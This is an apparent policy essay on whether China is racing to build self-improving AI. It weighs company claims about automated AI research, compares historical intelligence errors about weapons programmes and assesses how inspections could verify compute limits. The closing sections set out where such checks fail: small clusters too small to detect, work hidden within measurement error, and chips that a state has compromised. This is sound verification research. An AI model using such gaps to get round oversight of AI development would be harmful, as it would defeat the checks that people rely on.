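The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory founded in September 2024, has made the most striking Chinese claims about AI that improves AI. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality ties the institute's mission to national strategy and says it has received about 500 million yuan (some $75 million) in gifts and funding from companies.

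In September 2025 the institute published research on what it called a "self-evolving closed loop". As Qian describes it, software around an AI model records how AI agents use tools on real tasks and feeds these records directly into the model's training. The retrained model can then do more tasks and generate more records, though only the institute vouches for this loop.

That month the institute also said that an AI system that Liu Pengfei's team built could discover over 100 new network architectures in two days. A human expert needs 2,000 hours on average to find one, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations* (2025). A network architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside a model, which engineers choose before training.

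The claim almost certainly refers to ASI-Arch, a system described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A language model called the Researcher reads summaries of earlier experiments and human papers, proposes a new architecture and writes the code for it. The Engineer trains a small model with that architecture and scores it. The Analyzer compares the result with those of similar designs and notes what seems to have helped. The Researcher receives these notes through a shared memory for the next round.

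The team applied ASI-Arch to linear attention, a family of methods that reduces the computation a language model needs to process long texts. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by commercial standards. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture, and passed the team's filters. The team retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art under its own evaluation.

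It then tested the top five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Across the five, the average gain was 0.77 points on tests the system had used during its search and only 0.29 on new ones. The "over 100 new architectures" are therefore modest variations on one type of design, and most have never run in a model larger than 340 million parameters.

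The figure of two days is plausible, because Xu and colleagues report about 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which some 420 chips could supply in that time. A company with 10,000 H200 chips could supply them in two hours. A state could therefore do a good deal of automated research on small models without buying enough chips for anyone to notice, but it would need many more to find out whether the results hold for large models.

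ASI-Arch is not recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Its discoveries did not go into the language model that proposed the designs, so the Researcher had better notes in later rounds but was no more capable. Much of the material also came from people's earlier work, to which an AI model used by the team attributed 51.7% of the design ideas. The team released its code and all 105 architectures, which a group in a secret race would have had reason to withhold.

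*ASI-Evolve* (2026), a successor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, extends the method to training data and training algorithms. The system improved a separate small model by 0.97 points, compared with a human gain of 0.34. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* misreported this larger gain as the system being nearly three times faster than a human "at improving itself". Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas.

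In February 2026 the Shanghai Innovation Institute announced that another system, FARS, had produced 100 research papers in ten days, ahead of schedule. The number of papers does not show whether any of them was worthwhile.

Claims of recursive self-improvement often rest on weak evidence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Most tested whether the final system was better than the first, but only 22% checked two or more repeat runs of the whole process. Twenty-six claimed that the method of improvement had itself got better. Only four of those tested this directly, by giving the earlier and later methods the same starting system and budget and comparing what each produced.

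### How selling code becomes self-improvement

MiniMax is a Chinese AI company that its peers regard as purely commercial, according to Qian. When it released its M2.5 model in February 2026, MiniMax said the model was writing 80% of the new code added to the company's software. It also said M2.5 completed 30% of all company tasks on its own, in departments from research to human resources. Both figures come only from the company, which does not separate code for training AI from code for its apps or website.

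In the same announcement, MiniMax says it has turned most of its own tasks into training environments, in which a model attempts a piece of work and receives a reward for doing it well. It claims to have hundreds of thousands of these environments.

Together these practices can amount to recursive self-improvement even if nobody at the company intends it. MiniMax builds a coding model because customers will pay for one, and its engineers use the model because it saves them work. Some of the code they write with it trains the next model, and their daily tasks become exercises for that model. If the next model is better at coding, the engineers give it more of their work.

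*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement broadly enough to cover this case. Under its definition, the improvement can run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. The paper cautions that more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that coding takes up 30% of the time between one model and the next, and that AI removes 80% of the coding time. The cycle becomes 24% shorter (0.30 × 0.80). Removing all the coding time would shorten it by only 30%, because the rest goes on training runs, experiments and decisions about what to try. The process could keep accelerating only if AI took over more of that work, or if the models improved so much that each cycle achieved more.

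Qian found that neither the Shanghai institute nor MiniMax used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers have since become more open about this aim. CNA reported that MiniMax researchers, in an article titled "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", said a later model, M2.7, could update its memory and build skills while running training experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning.

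In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map called "The Last AI Built by Humans". In the first stage, AI carries out improvement procedures written by engineers. It next chooses how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining its methods for improving AI. The paper gives no timetable, but predicts that progress will be easier in software than in robotics.

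Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that it was "nonsense" to expect AI to start generating ever better AI by itself. He thinks it would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He may be right about whether the project can succeed, but for judging intentions it matters more that researchers at ByteDance, one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, have put their names to it.

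### Reading the Chinese signs together

The table sets out what a race would look like on each indicator, along with an innocent explanation that would account for similar conduct.

| Indicator | What a race would look like | Innocent explanation | Latest Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bought and built | The state admits every good chip it can get and pools them for training | Companies need chips to serve ordinary users | CNA, November 2026: about 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong; several companies have about 10,000 each |
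| State and private spending | Budgets far beyond what customers could repay | Investors expect AI products to make money | CNA, September 2026: Z.ai to put about 60% of $5 billion into new models and self-training |
| Power for data centres | New plants reserved for a few huge sites | Factories and homes need electricity | Qian's essay on pacing: about twice American generation, with almost two-thirds going to industry |
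| Secrecy of publication | Leading groups stop releasing models and methods | Companies protect trade secrets | Brookings, 2026: most leading Chinese models are free to download |
| Recruitment | Top researchers move to one programme and drop out of public view | A growing industry needs graduates | China Daily, September 2025: the Shanghai institute chose over 800 students from more than 3,300 applicants |
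| Automation of AI research | AI runs successive rounds of research on the largest models | AI makes software cheaper to write | MiniMax, February 2026: 80% of new code, by its own count |
| Central state project | One budget, one director and one deadline | Ordinary industrial policy | Qian, 2026: a bottom-up movement, "not a secretive Manhattan Project" |

The openness row is clearer evidence against a race than most of the others. Chinese developers give away models that American companies can study and copy, and the Shanghai Innovation Institute announced in March 2026 that it had released 45,000 environments for training software agents. Anyone who believed that a few months' lead in research would decide the future would be foolish to publish them. But a company that is behind has other reasons to be open. It can win users from American rivals with free models, and it has fewer secrets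 worth keeping. A Chinese laboratory that took the lead might well stop publishing.

The power and recruitment figures are nearly useless for judging intention, because almost any large economy would have similar ones and a secret programme would not advertise for students. The automation row is the most worrying, but it describes companies and gives little sign of what the government intends.

### Why the size of the gap reveals little

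Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA in September 2026 that American companies still appeared to be several months ahead. This agrees with the estimates from Sacks and Chinese researchers. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years is longer because it is inferred from computing power, while the shorter estimates are about the models themselves.

The gap also depends on the test. A company that sells coding tools could look level with American companies on coding but well behind them on academic questions. In MiniMax's published comparison, M2.5 scored 79.7 on a coding benchmark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 when both used the same supporting software. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, M2.5 scored 19.4 and Opus 4.6 scored 30.7.

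None of this is strong evidence of intention, because a country's position depends on its means as well as its effort. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips might be six months behind despite trying hard to catch up, and a country with plenty of chips might be just as far behind because it has little interest in leading.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, makes the gap even harder to interpret. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing it on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation is probably only part of the reason for their success, since the laboratories also publish real innovations. But a laboratory that relied on distillation would stay behind the leader however badly it wanted to win, because the leader has to build each model first. If American companies slowed down, the gap might shrink without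 any change in Chinese effort.

### The same test for the United States

The American laboratory OpenAI set a target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it already had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

Anthropic reported the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have to take the figure on trust, as they do MiniMax's.

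Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. MiniMax had claimed almost the same share three months earlier. Hardly anyone thinks MiniMax was ahead of Anthropic, so the share of code that AI writes must be a poor measure of how close a laboratory is to AI that improves itself. The share of research that AI leads would be a better measure if outsiders could check it.

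| Indicator | American evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Astral Codex Ten, 2025: about ten times China's total | Far more money and better access to chips |
| Spending | Brookings, 2026: $650 billion from four companies | Much of it pays for cloud services and current products |
| Power | Brookings, 2026: concern that data centres are raising energy prices | Any large AI industry needs electricity |
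| Secrecy | Brookings, 2026: most top models are closed | Companies want paying customers |
| Recruitment | Astral Codex Ten, 2025: Meta offered up to $1 billion for one researcher | Companies bid against one another for scarce talent |
| Automation | Anthropic, August 2026: Claude leads 26% of research and development | Automated research lowers costs |
| Central state project | No public one; private companies lead | The state leaves development to the market |

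Most of these signs have a commercial explanation, as the Chinese ones do. That explanation is weakest for automation, because OpenAI has said what it is trying to build and by when. But a company raising money has reasons to make its goal sound close.

### One leader and several followers

Neither government has behaved as if it were in an all-out race. Washington offered China hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that would have narrowed the American lead, and Beijing left most of them in Hong Kong. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that chip sales under discussion in 2025 could have cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. Those talks concerned a better chip, so the figure doesn't directly apply to the H200. Still, Washington would hardly have offered the H200s, or Beijing refused them, if both believed that a small lead would decide everything.

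The companies behave much more like racers. In the United States they bid against each other for researchers, build data centres on a scale that no Chinese company can match and publish targets for automating their own work. Several Chinese companies also want to automate their work, but they have far less money and fewer chips. Z.ai has openly stated this aim, and ByteDance's researchers have helped to describe the stages of such automation.

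The evidence therefore fits a race between companies, with a few American ones leading and several Chinese ones following. "One-sided race" described the companies reasonably well in 2025, when DeepSeek looked like the only Chinese laboratory seriously pursuing AGI. The phrase now exaggerates the difference in their aims, though it still describes the difference in scale. It fits the two states less well, because the US government has encouraged the American companies without running its own project, and the Chinese government has funded AGI research while holding back chips that would speed it up.

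The situation could change quickly if Beijing let in the 600,000 chips. Customs data and falling prices on the unofficial market would probably reveal the imports within months. The commercial explanation would still be the better one if the chips went to many companies and were mostly used to serve users, but it would be much harder to believe if they went to one or two laboratories that then stopped publishing.

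## Past denials and false alarms in weapons and space programmes

Governments have often had to judge a rival's secret programme from outside, and later evidence has sometimes shown whether they were right. The six cases below are among the best known and consist of two false denials, three alarms that were false or out of date, and one renunciation that inspectors confirmed.

### Two false denials

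The Soviet Union tried to land a crew on the Moon, failed, and then denied that it had ever been in a race. It maintained this denial until 1989, when a group of American aerospace engineers visited Moscow and learned that it was false, as Little recounts in *The Soviet Response to the Moon Landing* (2019). Readex's *Mishin Control* dates full disclosure to 1991.

The Soviet denial would have been true at first. The historian John Logsdon says in *New Secrets of Huge Soviet Moon Rocket Revealed* that Soviet leaders approved a giant rocket, the N-1, in June 1960 but did not assign it to a Moon landing until 1964. President Kennedy had committed the United States to a landing in May 1961, when the CIA was telling him it did not know whether the Soviets were heading for the Moon. Day and Siddiqi conclude in *Moon in the Crosshairs* that he was responding to a perception, not to a Soviet lunar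 programme. So the Americans raced alone for about three years, until the Soviets joined them.

The CIA wrote in April 1963 that the chances were "better than even" that the Soviets would try to land on the Moon first or close behind, according to a memorandum released to The Black Vault. Later in the decade its analysts studied a huge launch complex they called "J", and one judged that construction was too slow for a landing by the end of 1969, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In June 1969 the American agencies stopped hedging about whether the Soviet lunar programme existed, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*. An N-1 rocket blew up on 3 July, the President's daily brief reported the failure two days later, and satellites photographed the site in August, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*.

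The CIA therefore took about five years after the Soviet decision to be sure. The public had to wait another twenty, because the American government could not publish its photographs without harming national security. The false denial did the government little harm, since officials had never relied on it.

The Soviet Union also cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in April 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing, testing or transferring such weapons, according to a summary by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Moscow was then starting a massive expansion of its weapons programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, according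 to the historian Milton Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the cause was an accident at a military laboratory, the Jamestown Foundation notes. The scale of the work became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and added more details.

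It took 17 years from the signing of the treaty to learn this. The harm from the error is hard to measure because nobody used the weapons in a war, but any Western defences planned in those years were meant for a much smaller threat. Leitenberg also asked former Soviet officials and scientists whether an American disinformation effort had pushed Moscow into cheating, and concluded that it had not. The security dilemma probably does not explain this programme, although it does explain some others.

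### Three alarms that were false or out of date

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when it began. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German army was funding uranium research by the end of 1939. But in 1942 the army gave up on producing a bomb in time to affect the war and handed the work back to civilian researchers. That same year, the United States set up the Manhattan Project, partly to beat Germany to the bomb.

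In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found that Germany had no bomb programme, when its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that German physicists had left behind in Strasbourg. The fear of a German bomb had been out of date for more than two years. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion, though not all of this was due to the error, since the United States was also at war with Japan. Work on the bomb continued after the discovery. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project once he learned that there was no German programme, but hardly anyone followed him.

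The best-documented false alarm is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a 1958 American estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, said Soviet industry could put 100 ICBMs into service in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. In footnotes, the analysts said they had picked both numbers arbitrarily to illustrate capacity, and they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile.

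The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter in *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), an official CIA history. The history also sets the forecasts that the American agencies issued in February 1960 beside the number of launchers that the Soviets turned out to have:

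| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, the analysts had assumed they would deploy it in large numbers. But the SS-6 was huge and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tank for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

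Two CIA officers, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and worked out that a Soviet force of about 500 would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. They found no trace of such an effort. A working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force replied that American spying must be missing the evidence. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA's director forecast 400 and the Army and Navy 200. All of them had access to much the same information, and Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents suited each service's short-term interests.

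Better evidence came from August 1960, when American satellites began returning usable photographs of the Soviet Union. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, and photographs from that summer showed two ICBM complexes. In September the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the Office of the Historian has since published. The Air Force still put the number at about 50. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

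The September estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, but few of them could reach the United States.

Six months before this correction, Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) asked for ten more Polaris missile submarines than the 19 then planned, twice the production capacity for Minuteman missiles, and an extra $650 million in defence spending for the coming year. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 on Polaris submarines, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). It is unclear how many of these were built because of the false alarm, because Kennedy presented the spending as insurance against several uncertainties and might have wanted much of it anyway. The CIA's *History of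 the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) plays down the agency's part, arguing that its estimates contributed to the crisis but that Soviet successes in rocketry and public comparisons with American plans caused it. The false alarm led more clearly to the loss of U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which ended after the Soviets shot down Gary Powers's spy plane in May 1960 while it was searching for launch sites.

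The false alarm over Iraq had far worse consequences. Before they invaded in March 2003, the United States and Britain said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American intelligence had estimated in October 2002 that Iraq probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq denied having such weapons, which was essentially true. Charles Duelfer, who led the later stage of the American search, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. His predecessor, David Kay, had found remnants of old programmes, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons. The Acronym Institute notes that Kay's team could go anywhere it wanted.

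Saddam Hussein did much to discredit his government's denial. Duelfer said Saddam wanted the world to think he was better armed than he was, and American analysts had few sources in Iraq who could tell them otherwise (PBS, 2004). Saddam also wanted to end international sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons, according to Duelfer's findings in the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation. He therefore had reason to disarm and still behave as if he had something to hide. The war and occupation that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American troops.

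### A renunciation that inspectors confirmed

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then gave them up. Its government stopped production in November 1989, and the president ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. By 6 September 1991 workers had removed and melted down all the highly enriched uranium, the material that makes such a bomb explode. Ten days later the country's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect and inspectors could begin work. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) gives these dates.

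South Africa's first declaration to inspectors listed its nuclear materials and plants but left out its weapons programme. After almost a year of visits, the inspectors reported only "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts, according to Olli Heinonen in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, uses the case to teach the difference between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but to test completeness they have to look for things that nobody has listed.

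They did this mainly through uranium accounting. Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, is useful in such a bomb, and an enrichment plant concentrates it without creating any. The amount in the raw material should therefore equal the amount in the products and waste. If the records show less coming out than going in, they are wrong or someone has hidden material. The IAEA team went through thousands of operating records, calculated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made, and found that this matched the declared amount. The team also compared the identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the builders' logbooks.

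By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, and South Africa had let its team visit every site it asked to see. But officials had destroyed most of the secret documents before de Klerk's announcement, and they had kept no records of the ordinary uranium used in experimental devices. The IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

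### The six cases together

| Case | Claim or fear | What was true | What settled it | Time taken | Cost of acting on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Moon programme | Moscow was not trying to land a crew | It had a landing programme from 1964 | Satellite photographs, then Soviet disclosures | About 5 years for the CIA and 25 for the public | Little, because Washington did not rely on the denial |
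| Soviet biological weapons | Moscow was obeying the 1972 ban | It had 40–50 facilities, in a programme ten times the Western estimate | Defectors | 17 years | Defences planned for too small a threat |
| German atomic bomb | Germany might build one first | The army gave up the attempt in 1942 | Captured papers | More than 2 years after the army gave up | Some part of the $2 billion Manhattan Project |
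| Missile gap | 140–200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Satellite photographs and a spy | 4 years | Some part of the 1961 build-up, and the U-2 flights |
| Iraq | 100–500 tonnes of chemical agents, and other programmes | Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles after 1991 | A search of the occupied country | 18 months from the invasion | A war that killed more than 100,000 people |
| South Africa | It had dismantled all its weapons | It had | Records, uranium accounts and site visits | 6 months for the main finding and 17 years for the wider one | None known |

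We can't use this table to estimate how often states lie about such programmes. These cases are famous because each involved a dramatic lie, scare or confession. Historians have little to write about when a government truthfully denies a programme and is believed, and they can't write about a deception that nobody ever uncovers. Three of the six cases also concern the Soviet Union. But the cases can show how intelligent people with access to secret information went wrong.

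One cause was treating a rival's capacity as its plan. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce, and many Americans in the debate took it as a description of what Soviet leaders intended to produce. People who conclude from China's electricity supply that it is racing to build AGI make a similar inference.

False boasts misled outsiders as much as false denials did. Khrushchev and Saddam both gained from seeming stronger than they were, and outsiders guarding against concealment were less prepared for exaggeration. Claims by Chinese and American companies about self-improving AI warrant the same caution about exaggeration.

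### When finding nothing means something

As the earlier Bayesian examples showed, failing to find a programme is informative only if the search would probably have found one. In the missile gap case, the search for Soviet ICBMs met this condition fairly well, because an ICBM complex was large, took many months to build and resembled the launch pads at the Soviet test range. By September 1961 American agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put such complexes.

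If, for example, each complex had a 50% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of them would be 25% with two complexes but about one in a million with twenty. Photographs could therefore rule out a huge Soviet force long before they could rule out a small one.

The calculation fails if one disguise covers every site. Biopreparat's facilities could all pass for civilian ones. An analyst fooled by one would probably be fooled by the rest, so having dozens of facilities did not make the programme much easier to detect. Analysts needed someone who had worked inside to explain what the facilities were for.

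UN inspectors searched Iraq for almost four months before the invasion and found no stockpiles. This should have lowered the estimates, but many officials expected Iraq to hide its weapons well, as it had hidden a biological programme from inspectors in the early 1990s. The Air Force had explained the missing Soviet launch sites the same way in 1960, with more reason, since the U-2 had never flown over large parts of the Soviet Union. But analysts who attribute every empty search to better concealment can't learn from the results. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what they would expect to find if the programme existed, as Proctor and Inlow did with their construction workers.

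Even a very thorough search leaves some doubt. Duelfer's team had free access to Iraq for more than a year and still reported a small possibility that some weapons remained.

### How far AI resembles these cases

AI is closer to the biological weapons case than to the missile gap. A satellite can show the size of a large data centre but not its purpose, and experiments as small as the Shanghai ones leave almost nothing to see. Outsiders are more likely to notice the largest training runs, but they would have to learn the purpose some other way.

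Analysts judging a rival's AI work would probably have more people to ask than those who judged past weapons and space programmes. Private companies do most AI development with little state oversight, unlike the nuclear and space programmes of the past, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Their researchers publish papers, give away models and move between rival companies, sometimes across the Pacific, as Tencent's chief AI scientist did. The Soviet bioweapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to tell foreigners about his work. A secret AI project that drew on this workforce would risk many leaks, and outsiders might notice if well-known researchers suddenly went quiet. But civilian work also provides good cover for a military project, and a government that leaves AI to companies may not know how far they have got.

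Experts would also find it harder to agree on what counts as finding the programme. American analysts in 1961 disagreed about how many launchers the Soviets had, but they agreed on what a launcher was. The IAEA could weigh uranium and calculate how much a plant might have produced. There is no accepted unit for progress towards AGI, and two experts with full access to a laboratory might disagree about whether its coding agents were an ordinary product or the start of recursive self-improvement.

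Time may be the most serious difference between these cases and AI. Outside assessment took four years to disprove the missile gap and 17 to reveal the scale of Biopreparat, whereas OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and Chinese companies seem to be only months behind. Only South Africa's case produced an answer within six months, and its government had already disarmed, opened its surviving records and let inspectors choose where to go.

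## What inspection and technical monitoring could confirm

Inspectors could check South Africa's sites and uranium, but they can't check whether a government has no interest in AGI. A government that says it has no interest and wants others to verify this would first have to turn the statement into a promise about what it will and won't do.

### Turning the statement into a rule

A government might promise that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Inspectors could then investigate how many chips the country has and whether enough of them ran long enough to break the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training above a compute limit, but the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a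 thousandfold difference.

A government could also declare all its large data centres, including who owns them and what their chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), bases its scheme on such declarations. It defines a large data centre as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips.

A ban on certain kinds of automated research would come closest to a promise not to pursue recursive self-improvement, but it is the hardest to write. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests one possible version, which would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The test requirement is unreliable because, as Scher notes, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The cap on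 code would probably stop companies such as MiniMax from building the coding models they sell, so a government with no interest in AGI might still refuse to sign.

All these rules are narrower than the original claim. A country that obeyed a compute limit could still want AGI and try to build it with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that a rule may fail to serve its purpose, since a model trained with little compute isn't necessarily safe. At best, inspectors could confirm that a state is limiting its AI work in certain ways. Someone who fears losing control of AI could accept that, whatever the state's leaders wanted, if the rule covered the dangerous work.

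### A training run and an experiment

Whether anyone can check a limit depends largely on which limit is chosen. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, on chips that each deliver an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

10^26 FLOP / (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP a second

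1.16 × 10^19 / (4 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000 chips

29,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 40 megawatts (MW)

A research experiment a hundred times smaller would need about 290 chips and 0.4 MW. The table applies the same assumptions to the limits in the four proposals.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Proposals that ban anything larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | One |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | One |
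| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | None |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | Two |

A site drawing 400 MW is hard to hide, while one drawing 0.4 MW could be almost any medium-sized business. A loose limit is therefore much easier to check than a strict one, but it also permits much larger models.

Research on self-improvement may need fewer than 290 chips. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. The Shanghai researchers' ASI-Arch project used about 20,000 chip-hours, which eight chips could supply in 15 weeks.

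Researchers would still need more chips to test their best ideas in large models, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing those tests. Scher suggests that inspectors check large training runs at declared sites for unpublished methods. This would make it harder for a secret project to use those sites for its final step, though it could still use a large site of its own that nobody had found.

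### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it obeyed the rule, whether the declared sites were also used for something else, and whether there are undeclared sites. They propose six "layers" of checks, each meant to answer all four questions independently of the others.

| Layer | What it observes | Whose consent it needs | How mature it is | What it could miss |
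|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, code and data a chip used | The chip's owner and maker | Early versions exist but are probably not secure against a state | Older chips, or chips that someone has compromised |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The site's owner and government | The strongest versions require new hardware | Traffic that it can't read |
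| Sensors beside the chips | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The site's owner and government | Several technical problems remain unsolved | Work small enough to hide in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | The government, if staff are to have real protection | Ready to use | A small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and admissions | The government and the employer | Ready to use | People who lie well |
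| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Nobody's | In use already | Well-guarded projects |

Chips with built-in security features would give inspectors the most detailed view. Such a chip would start only with approved software, which would record the model, code and data behind each result and sign the record with a secret key. An inspector who trusted the key could trust the record, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the inspector would often have to trust a chip that the other side had designed, made or held for years. Baker and colleagues think current chips, and probably the next generation, would not withstand attacks by a determined state. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion.

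Separate devices avoid part of this problem because both sides can take them apart and examine them. A network tap copies a sample of the data moving through a cluster, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced. Sensors give less direct evidence. If a company declares a training run that should take 20 days but its chips draw full power for 30, inspectors would want to know what the chips were doing for the other ten. Inspectors can also rerun random segments of the declared run on chips they trust and check whether the results match.

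Inspectors can then use compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes. They add up the hours that a site's chips could have worked, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. In another invented example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the measurements are accurate to within 5%, up to 360,000 chip-hours of work could go undetected. That is only about half a percent of the training run in the earlier example, but 18 times what ASI-Arch used.

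Scher and Thiergart also favour a physical restriction that requires no access to code. Engineers could connect 128 chips closely to one another but let very little data in or out of the group. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others in a large training run. The restriction would limit automated research much less, because AI agents that plan experiments and write code also produce mostly text.

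### Counting the chips

All these devices monitor chips that inspectors already know about. Scher and Thiergart would start more simply, by having inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Governments could do this immediately if they agreed to it. It would show where the chips were, but little about how their owners used them.

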